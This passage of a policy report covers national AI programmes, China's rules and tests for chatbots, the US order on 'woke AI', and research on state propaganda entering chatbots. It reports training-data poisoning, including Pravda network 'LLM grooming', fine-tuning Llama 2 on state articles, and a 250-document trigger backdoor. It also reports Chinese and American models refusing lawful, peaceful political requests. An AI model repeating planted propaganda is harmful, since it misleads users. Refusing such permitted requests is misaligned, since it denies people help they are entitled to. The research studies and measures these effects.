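South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models. It budgeted about 530 billion won ($390 million) and aimed for 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. That October, Nvidia agreed to supply the country with 260,000 chips, up to 50,000 of them for the government. The science ministry is strict about what counts as Korean, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's biggest internet company, because its model used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen.

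The estimates below show roughly what this computing could do if every chip performed like an H100, ran at 40 per cent of its rated speed and did nothing else. They use 10^26 operations, the figure in both the Chinese draft and the old American rule, as a reasonable mark for a very large training run.

| Programme | Public budget or target | Chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Realistic aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
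| One EU gigafactory | Part of €20 billion, with private investors | 100,000 | About 1 month | A European model some months behind the frontier |
| Britain's Isambard-AI | £225 million for the machine | 5,448 | About 18 months | Research, testing and specialised models |
| South Korea's public share | 530 billion won for the model teams | 50,000 | About 2 months | A strong Korean-language model for government and industry |

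Besides computing power, a developer needs data, experienced researchers and enough chips left over for failed experiments and for serving customers. A target such as 95 per cent of the frontier's performance rises with each new generation of models, so a country has to pay again each time. All three programmes run on American chips, so Washington would keep some influence over any of them, though it could not switch off a finished model.

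### Build, combine or bargain

A national model can be worth building even if it doesn't match the frontier. A government can run it on its own computers, use it for secret documents and train it on the country's own language and laws. It also limits the damage from a cut-off. In the cost formula from the first section, with σ = 2, a country that gets 99 per cent of its AI from American companies sees its costs rise a hundredfold if it loses access to them. At 90 per cent, they rise tenfold. A mediocre model that people actually use for a tenth of the work is therefore worth far more in a crisis than in an ordinary year.

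Downloading a Chinese model and running it domestically would be much cheaper. Beijing could restrict future releases, but it could not take back a copy already downloaded. ORF Middle East notes, however, that published weights do not reveal the training data or rule out hidden flaws, so the user exchanges one dependence for another. Washington may also discourage the use of Chinese models. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the Pentagon from using models by ten Chinese developers, or models substantially derived from them. If that becomes law, a Swedish or Korean arms maker that has built its software on Qwen may have to replace the model to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

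Ito (2026), in *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, argues for combining several suppliers. Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat, co-founded Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that works on making different models cooperate, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. He thinks AI changes too fast for a national model to stay competitive, and that cutting a country off from one supplier is pointless if it can quickly switch to another. He adds that governments must be able to test models themselves, or others will shape their choices.

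Switching between suppliers only helps if a single event can't cut off all of them. Suppose a ministry uses three suppliers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of cutting it off in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. If all three are American and the risk is an order from Washington that covers them all, the chance is still one in ten. The ministry therefore needs at least one supplier outside American jurisdiction, and its staff need to use that supplier often enough to be able to switch to it.

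The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, favours bargaining. It supports national models where countries can build them, but thinks a country like Australia can't realistically compete with the leading superpowers in every area of AI. AI needs minerals, chips, energy and land, and a country that supplies one of these can ask for a share in the result. Lowy wants Australia to use its minerals and renewable energy to bargain alongside like-minded countries, because one country alone is easy to ignore.

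Europe's best source of leverage is ASML, whose monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines is stronger than any AI developer's position. But refusing to deliver new machines would take years to hurt American AI companies, whereas Anthropic had about ninety minutes to comply with the June order. Withholding spare parts and maintenance would work faster, but it would damage TSMC and every European company that buys its chips. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American components.

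Such a threat is therefore a poor response to a sudden cut-off. It could be more useful beforehand, in negotiating a written promise of notice, continued service and early access for those who defend hospitals, banks and power grids. These defenders have the most reason to want such a promise, because open models that are good enough for an ordinary office arrive too late for them.

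## China's control over which chatbots its public can use and what they say

The controls described so far determine who may use a model. A government can also try to influence what people learn from one, and China has detailed rules for doing this at home. Some of the effects also reach foreign users through the models that Chinese companies publish, but nobody has yet shown that they change what those users believe.

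Governments can shape information through AI in four ways:

1. They can block foreign models at home, which leaves the public with domestic ones.
2. They can set conditions on what a model says and close services that break them.
3. They can plant material online for models to learn during training or find in a web search.
4. They can withhold a model from foreigners in order to influence what those foreigners read.

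China openly blocks foreign chatbots and sets conditions for its own. Text written by the Chinese state also reaches models trained in other countries, though China may not have planned this. Withholding a model to influence foreign readers is still hypothetical. The United States justified its June 2026 order on security grounds, and China's October draft leaves foreigners free to use Chinese chatbots over the internet.

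### Blocking and registration

China began to block ChatGPT in February 2023, about three months after its launch, as Pan and Xu note in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. That August, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect and gave such blocking a more specific legal basis. Under Article 20, the internet regulator must have other agencies take "technical measures" against foreign services that do not meet China's rules. American developers also exclude users in China.

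The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the mainland public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, as well as obscenity and false information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities.

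Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice covers most public chatbots. Pan and Xu describe this as government approval before release. They count 238 services that registered in 2024, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* gives totals of 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025. Officials also check companies after launch. The regulator reported that during a 2025 campaign the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and that other developers blocked politically sensitive content more accurately.

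The government says it aims to promote the "healthy development" of the technology, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight. Much of Article 4's list of banned content would be uncontroversial elsewhere, since many democracies also restrict incitement to terrorism or racial discrimination. But the article also bans harming the nation's image, a phrase the measures do not define, and this ban can cover even true statements.

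### The test a chatbot has to pass

A national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), explains how to carry out the assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it, as did several universities and a research institute of the police ministry.

The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest concern matters such as copyright, privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields like medicine. Assessors then test the model with three sets of questions:

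| What the questions test | Minimum number in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The questions that a chatbot should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and it may refuse only 15 in a sample of 300. A developer therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything about Chinese politics. The developer has to train the chatbot to give answers that an assessor will accept, and the official answer is the easiest to defend.

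The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's output before any other software processes it. A filter in the app cannot make up for a model that often gives unacceptable answers, so developers have a strong reason to train the restrictions into the weights.

Developers must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Assessors must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. Providers must monitor what users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

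The standard is formally a recommendation, although it is meant to support registration. CSET, the American research centre that translated it, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely to release new models.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. Four of the models were Chinese, and five were versions of OpenAI's GPT or Meta's Llama. The researchers took the subjects from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked the questions in both Chinese and English, except with Baidu's Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.

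When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. That answer would mislead a user, though it could be an ordinary error, since models invent facts about people they know little about.

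Most of those models date from 2023. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, most of them newer, with a more precise method. It used 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. A third concerned China, a third a foreign democracy and a third an invented place, and the three sets were otherwise identical. In English, four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86 per cent of the requests about China but only 24 per cent of those about the foreign democracy. Kimi drew up a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it pointed the user to official channels.

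The same four models refused 60 per cent of requests for help in organising people, against 33 per cent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise support for the government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly left much criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people together. But the models are less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42 per cent of requests that merely criticised the government.

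American models refused 23 per cent of the requests about China and almost none of the others, so caution about China is not limited to Chinese companies. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models refused outright less often but avoided the question more. Evasive answers made up 23 per cent of the total in Chinese and 2 per cent in English, so a test that counts only refusals would miss much of the avoidance in Chinese.

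#### The American government's measurements

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025, using 190 open questions in English and Chinese about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates were fairly low, however. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

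Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions in four languages. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek because the questions were different.

The US government is China's rival, and CAISI is part of its Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had an obvious interest in finding faults, and it chose which claims to count as misleading. Its results are nevertheless consistent with those of the university researchers.

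#### Newer models answer more and refuse less

Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models in five languages for the testing company Vals AI. He found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refuse political questions and often endorse the official position in their answers. Liu and colleagues found many more refusals in the same year, probably because they asked models for help with political activity as well as for information. A standard that penalises both unacceptable answers and unnecessary refusals would tend to shift models from refusal to endorsement, though better training in general could also have caused the shift.

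The Chinese models sometimes depart from the Party's line. When asked in English whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the evidence. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China when Ozerov asked in Chinese, but the difference was much larger in the Chinese models. Telling a model that it was working for a company in the United States generally made it more critical of China.

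Such scores depend on what the tester counts as bias. Ozerov counts agreement with an official position as a pro-China lean, even though some official positions are correct. Aleph Alpha, a German developer that competes with the Chinese companies, instead measured how often answers were balanced. It found that models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 per cent of cases across 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

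### Deliberate restriction or censored training text?

A Chinese model might avoid political subjects even if no rule required it. Censors have removed so much from the Chinese internet that a model trained on what remains may have little information about a protest or a dissident. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some apparent refusals occurred because the model had no information about the politician. State media fill part of the gap that censorship leaves in the training data.

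In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of training data, for long passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

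The researchers further trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model with little Chinese in its training data, on 6,400 state-scripted articles. Its answers in Chinese were then more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction. Censored and state-written text can therefore make a model's answers more favourable to the government without any order to the company that trains it.

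American models are a useful comparison because they learn from some of the same Chinese text but do not have to pass the Chinese test. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) examined 1,200 answers per language from DeepSeek-R1 and from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. In simplified Chinese, it classed 6.8 per cent of DeepSeek's answers and 4.8 per cent of OpenAI's as propaganda. The gap disappeared in English. OpenAI's rate in simplified Chinese was about 70 per cent of DeepSeek's, so training text may account for much of the problem. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 17 models about Taiwan's sovereignty, and 15 of them took measurably different positions in Chinese and in English.

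Refusals are harder to explain by training text alone. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to separate the possible causes:

- **Language.** If censored Chinese text were the whole explanation, Chinese models should answer much more freely in English. They did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models.
- **Subject.** On 30 less sensitive questions, about things that people can look up on China's censored search engine Baidu, the Chinese models behaved much more like the foreign ones. Weaker technology or different customers would have affected these questions too.
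- **Date.** ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least. This is weak evidence, since it is one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference.

Pan and Xu think that the rules probably matter but do not claim to have proved it. Liu and colleagues do not claim proof either. They swapped the place names in their requests, which rules out general caution as the explanation for the refusals but does not rule out the influence of training text. They also ruled out simple confusion by asking the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. The three models that always cooperated recognised that 95 per cent of the purely critical requests did not involve organising other people, so the models had refused many requests that they could correctly identify as only expressing an opinion.

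A filter outside the model is easier to recognise. On 17 November 2026 a researcher for AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) asked DeepSeek's chatbot in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. The chatbot found 29 results, opened five pages and began to summarise them before the text vanished from the screen. A gap in training data cannot remove words that a model has already written, so a separate filter almost certainly deleted them.

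### What travels with downloaded weights

A foreign company that downloads a Chinese model gets only some of these restrictions:

| Restriction | Where it operates | Does it come with the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Block on foreign chatbots | Chinese networks | No |
| Keyword filters, deleted answers, suspended accounts | The provider's own service | No |
| Trained refusals and official positions | The weights | Yes, until someone retrains the model |
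| Missing or one-sided knowledge | The weights | Yes, until new training supplies the missing facts |

CAISI found bias in DeepSeek's model weights, which anyone can run on their own computers, TechRepublic reports. Alibaba's Qwen, which American companies such as Airbnb and Uber use, does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*.

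The effects can extend beyond China. When CEIAS asked models about human rights, opposition groups and minorities in other countries, some recited China's official positions instead. Kimi did this in about a third of its answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Liu and colleagues found the Chinese models far less restrictive on foreign countries, but both findings can hold, because a model can agree to help with a foreign petition and still describe foreign politics in Beijing's terms. Ozerov also found official Chinese terms for Taiwan in routine work that had little to do with politics. OpenAI's latest image model used such terms too, though it is unclear whether this was a mistake.

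#### Can other developers remove it?

The evidence is mixed on whether developers can remove the official slant from Chinese models. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on these models struggled to remove it. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen lean less towards China, but that the original lean sometimes returns.

The San Francisco company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that DeepSeek's censorship did not carry over. It gave both models 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that did not mention it. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new one answered that the Chinese state had held them in "internment-type facilities". Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone,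 new research shows*, notes that the company tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship was lost.

The two results are compatible. A developer who continues training a Chinese model starts with all its learned behaviour, including any censorship, and has to overwrite it. Training a different model on the Chinese model's answers passes on mainly what those answers contain, and answers about finance or programming contain little about Uyghurs. CTGT sells customised models and would benefit if customers stopped worrying about inherited censorship, though it says the models it sells do not use Chinese ones.

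Users can also download a version that someone else has already changed. On 31 October 2026, the company Interpretic AI released a copy of Qwen3.8-27B from which it had removed the censorship, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). No outsider had replicated the company's measurements by 1 November 2026.

#### A by-product that Beijing cannot update

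The Interim Measures apply only to services for the mainland public, so they do not require a company to restrict a model it offers solely to foreigners. But a company that trains one model for both markets exports the restrictions. This looks more like a by-product of domestic censorship than a campaign to persuade foreigners, although Beijing may welcome the result.

Downloaded weights would also be much less suited to such a campaign than a hosted chatbot, because nobody in China can change them when something new happens. In July 2025, news broke that food containing industrial pigments had given hundreds of Chinese children lead poisoning. When testers for *Controlling information in the age of AI* asked DeepSeek about the scandal, it replied that the government's priority was to protect people's lives and health, and it gave only similar answers to further questions. Foreigners are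 exposed to this kind of control if they use a Chinese company's own chatbot, but not if they run the weights themselves.

Text in training data reaches further than either, since it also affects American models. Waight and colleagues think its influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, but they warn that governments now have a reason to produce such text deliberately. Fortune (2026) likewise found no evidence that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the American companies' models.

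### Do foreign users change their minds?

No known study has measured whether using a Chinese model changes what foreigners think about China. An effect is plausible, because experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's opinions on other subjects. The closest test is *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), which found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether participants thought it was American or Chinese. This suggests that people do not discount an argument just because they believe a Chinese model made it. But every participant was actually talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the experiment cannot show what a real Chinese model would have persuaded them of. The conversations also lasted only three rounds and did not cover Taiwan or trade.

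Most foreigners who use Chinese models probably encounter little censorship and few official narratives. Many use the models for programming, and those who ask about politics in English get fewer official narratives than those who ask in Chinese. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) found that censorship had done little to deter foreign customers, which suggests that few of them encounter it or mind when they do.

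Chinese speakers abroad are more exposed. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship in every model it tested, and warns that information controls designed for people in China now reach the diaspora. A student in Toronto who asks about Tiananmen in Chinese may get a worse answer than a classmate who asks in English. Pan and Xu add that people who already know about a subject lose little when a chatbot refuses to discuss it, but those looking for basic facts may not notice that anything is missing. The Swedish agency raises a similar problem, that users in Europe may not know when a chatbot is built on a Chinese model.

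A better experiment would randomly assign people to a Chinese or non-Chinese model for several weeks of ordinary use in their own language, and compare their views before and after. It would need a large sample, because most people rarely ask a chatbot about China.

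## Attempts by other governments to steer what models say

China tests how chatbots answer political questions before the public can use them, and other governments have tried to influence models by different means. The United States requires AI sold to federal agencies to be politically neutral. A network of pro-Russian websites publishes millions of articles that chatbots may find in a search or learn in training. The UAE reportedly wants a version of ChatGPT that follows its political line. The American rules are public, but much of the case against Russia depends on inference, and the claim about the UAE depends on unnamed sources.

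### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, the day he created the AI Exports Program, Trump also signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions accurately and indicates uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers do not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. The second exception would apparently let a supplier sell a politically slanted chatbot if it disclosed the slant to users.

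OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, sets out what suppliers must show. Agencies have to request four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask for the model's standing instructions, the kinds of answers its filters block and the results of the supplier's own bias tests. It can also ask what training took place outside the United States and what the supplier changed to comply with another government's rules. OMB tells agencies not to demand a model's weights if they can avoid it.

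These terms apply to every request or order for a language model issued after 11 December 2025. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff instructions on them in May. National security systems and models obtained under a free open-source licence are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Under the order (White House, 2025), an agency can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation, and the supplier must then pay for taking the model out of service. One slanted answer would not be enough to end a contract, because the supplier first gets a reasonable period to fix the problem.

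None of these documents shows whether any model's answers have changed. Unlike the Chinese standard, the memo contains no test questions or pass marks, and agencies can rely on suppliers' reports about themselves. Researchers could put the same political questions to models released before and after July 2025, but developers retrain their models for many reasons, so a difference would not prove that the order caused it. A difference between the versions sold to agencies and to everyone else would be better evidence.

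If answers did change, foreign users could be affected too, because a developer that adjusts a model for the US government may well sell the same model abroad. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo does not ban any particular model, but that the federal government buys so much that its terms can affect how companies build their products.

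#### Neutrality or political pressure?

The US government argues that it is acting as a customer. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. Supporters could cite Google, which in 2024 stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate pictures. Few people would object to requiring truthfulness or neutrality from a chatbot that answers questions about taxes or benefits.

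The order's text supports the view that it is political pressure. Its title names one side's ideas as the problem, and its opening section singles out "diversity, equity and inclusion". At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models "and neither do other countries", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). He also urged all American companies to reject Marxism in their technology, which goes beyond what agencies buy. Officials who hold these views will help decide what counts as neutral. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 may also persuade suppliers to do more than the order's wording requires.

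An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that the memo is too weak because it lets suppliers assess themselves and largely does not apply to existing contracts. A vague rule with little testing gives officials room to enforce it selectively. Whether agencies apply the rule to Grok would be a good test of the government's neutrality. Grok's developer, xAI, has acknowledged that a change to its software steered the chatbot towards a particular political topic.

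### How the Pravda network reaches chatbots

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites, about 40 of which are in Russian and have addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (Axios, 2025) reports that the network produces no original content and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, an American company that tracks misinformation, put the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles.

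Hardly anyone reads these sites. The Decoder cites traffic data showing fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them. This suggests the network is writing for machines, though it does not prove it. In January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is good evidence of that ambition, but it does not show that the effort has succeeded.

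The articles can reach a chatbot through search. When a user asks about a recent event, the chatbot sends a query to a search engine, reads some of the pages it gets back and writes an answer from them. If only Pravda sites have covered the supposed event, the chatbot may have nothing else to read. An article can affect answers soon after it appears, but the AI company can block the sites just as quickly.

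The articles can also reach models through training, which is slower. Automated programs called crawlers copy the articles along with billions of other web pages. Developers filter the copies and train their next models on what remains. Anything a model learns this way stays in its weights, even if the developer later blocks the website.

In Russia itself ChatGPT is officially unavailable, but under OpenAI's own rules.

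### Why the audits disagree

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and reported that they repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time. A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a figure of 5 per cent. They put each of 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim, and about two thirds of those came from Gemini.

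The difference in questions explains only part of the gap. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's own report, and another five closely followed obscure claims in Pravda articles. The other three concerned falsehoods that well-known news outlets had already debunked. The two teams also counted differently. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer only if it confirmed the false claim. They argue that NewsGuard counted such answers together with ones that repeated a claim to flag it as disinformation. Outsiders cannot easily check this because NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its rules for classifying answers. NewsGuard's later figure of 24 per cent, in its *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), includes cases in which a chatbot failed to respond.

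Thirty-four of the 416 answers linked to a Pravda site, 14 in response to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in response to the researchers' own narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and see little evidence of deliberate manipulation. But a propagandist can create and fill a void by inventing an event that no real journalist would cover. The pattern is evidence against large-scale poisoning of training data, which should affect broad questions too, and is what one would expect from a network that targets search results.

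Four larger or more specialised studies followed in 2026:

- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe the largest. They generated 6,000 questions automatically from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) did almost the opposite, asking only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets ignore.
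- The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims by a propaganda group that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded, as InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports.
- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, studied the sources that chatbots cited during Latvia's parliamentary election.

The first three measured something close enough to the 2025 audits for a rough comparison:

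| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13, mostly narrow | Confirming a false claim | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA | Claims by one propaganda group | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
| GDI | Subjects without mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning | About 70% |
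| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10%, and lower for ordinary news questions |

GDI's figure falls sharply if only answers that presented the claim as true are counted. Mistral's model did this in 48 per cent of the answers that repeated a claim and Anthropic's Claude in 28 per cent, which is about 34 per cent of all Mistral's answers and 20 per cent of Claude's. The answers also varied between attempts. When GDI asked Mistral's model eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, some answers presented it as fact and others stated that there was no evidence for it.

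The choice of questions probably explains most of the remaining difference. Suppose that one in every hundred questions about the war concerns a data void, and that chatbots repeat a false claim in 70 per cent of those answers but only 2 per cent of the others. GDI's audit would then find a rate of 70 per cent, a survey of ordinary questions would find about 2.7 per cent, and both would be right. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often users ask about data voids, which is why Alyukov and colleagues want the companies to publish summary data.

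#### State media that does not hide

Secret networks may matter less than Russia's official media. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. Answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6 per cent of cases, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The Pravda network made up only 1 per cent of those citations, and openly Russian media and institutions made up most of the rest. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified sources as state-owned. The share did not rise as the election approached, so the researchers attribute this more to how assistants choose sources than to a coordinated campaign. They found a similar pattern in Russian-language answers about Sweden's election.

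Desmarais (2025), in *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds*, reports that an earlier study by a British think tank found Russian state sources in almost one in five chatbot answers about Ukraine, and more often when the question was biased.

The European Union blocked the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, but a Reporters Without Borders investigation found that most chatbots still give users access to sanctioned Russian media, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Blocking sites inside a chatbot may not stop it from agreeing with false claims either. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 out of 34 to one. About as many answers as before agreed with the false claim, though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

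A developer can also remove such material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data, citing the EU's broadcasting sanctions as one reason.

### What reaches the training data

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024. A year later it held about 40,000, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). That is still a tiny number, since a single monthly release of the archive contains about 2 billion items.

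DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, tested whether propaganda in Common Crawl's web archive had entered a model. It gave an open-weight Meta model the first sentence of an RT article about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, and the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the same test failed to reproduce material from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so being archived does not guarantee that text enters a model. The group could not test the Pravda articles because most appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

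DFRLab nevertheless thinks the articles will "almost certainly" skew future answers. It cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a large model. The experiment trained models to produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase, which is much simpler than changing how a model describes a war. The evidence so far shows that propaganda can enter training data, but not that training on Pravda articles has changed a leading model's answers.

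*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state media articles in collections that developers use for training. Among the English state media pages, the share from outlets whose content the state controls rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. The recent part of that rise occurred mainly because independent public broadcasters blocked crawlers, while most controlled outlets did not. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025, but the share was far higher in some smaller languages, including Belarusian (7.8 per cent) and Uyghur (17.8 per cent).

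The United States was the largest source of state media in English, with 15.7 million pages. More than half of these came from outlets now classed as controlled, because the database the researchers used changed its rating of Voice of America's parent agency in 2025. Li and colleagues also gave models state media articles to consult on territorial disputes. The models' answers moved towards the claims of the country that published the articles, and the shift was largest when the articles were in English for foreign readers.

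*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, likewise notes that good newspapers often charge readers or block crawlers, while state media from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China is free. It recommends that AI companies rank these state outlets lower and that federal purchasing standards require openness about which sources chatbots cite. American procurement rules would then be aimed at foreign propaganda as well as domestic bias.

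#### How large the effect is

Waight and colleagues showed that articles from Chinese state media can change an open-weight model's answers. They also tested commercial models by giving them the first ten words of phrases typical of state-coordinated articles. The models correctly completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from other Chinese websites. This suggests that the models had learned from state-coordinated articles.

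The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about half, as expected by chance. Larger models showed a stronger effect when another model judged the answers, at 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. Questions from real users gave similar results.

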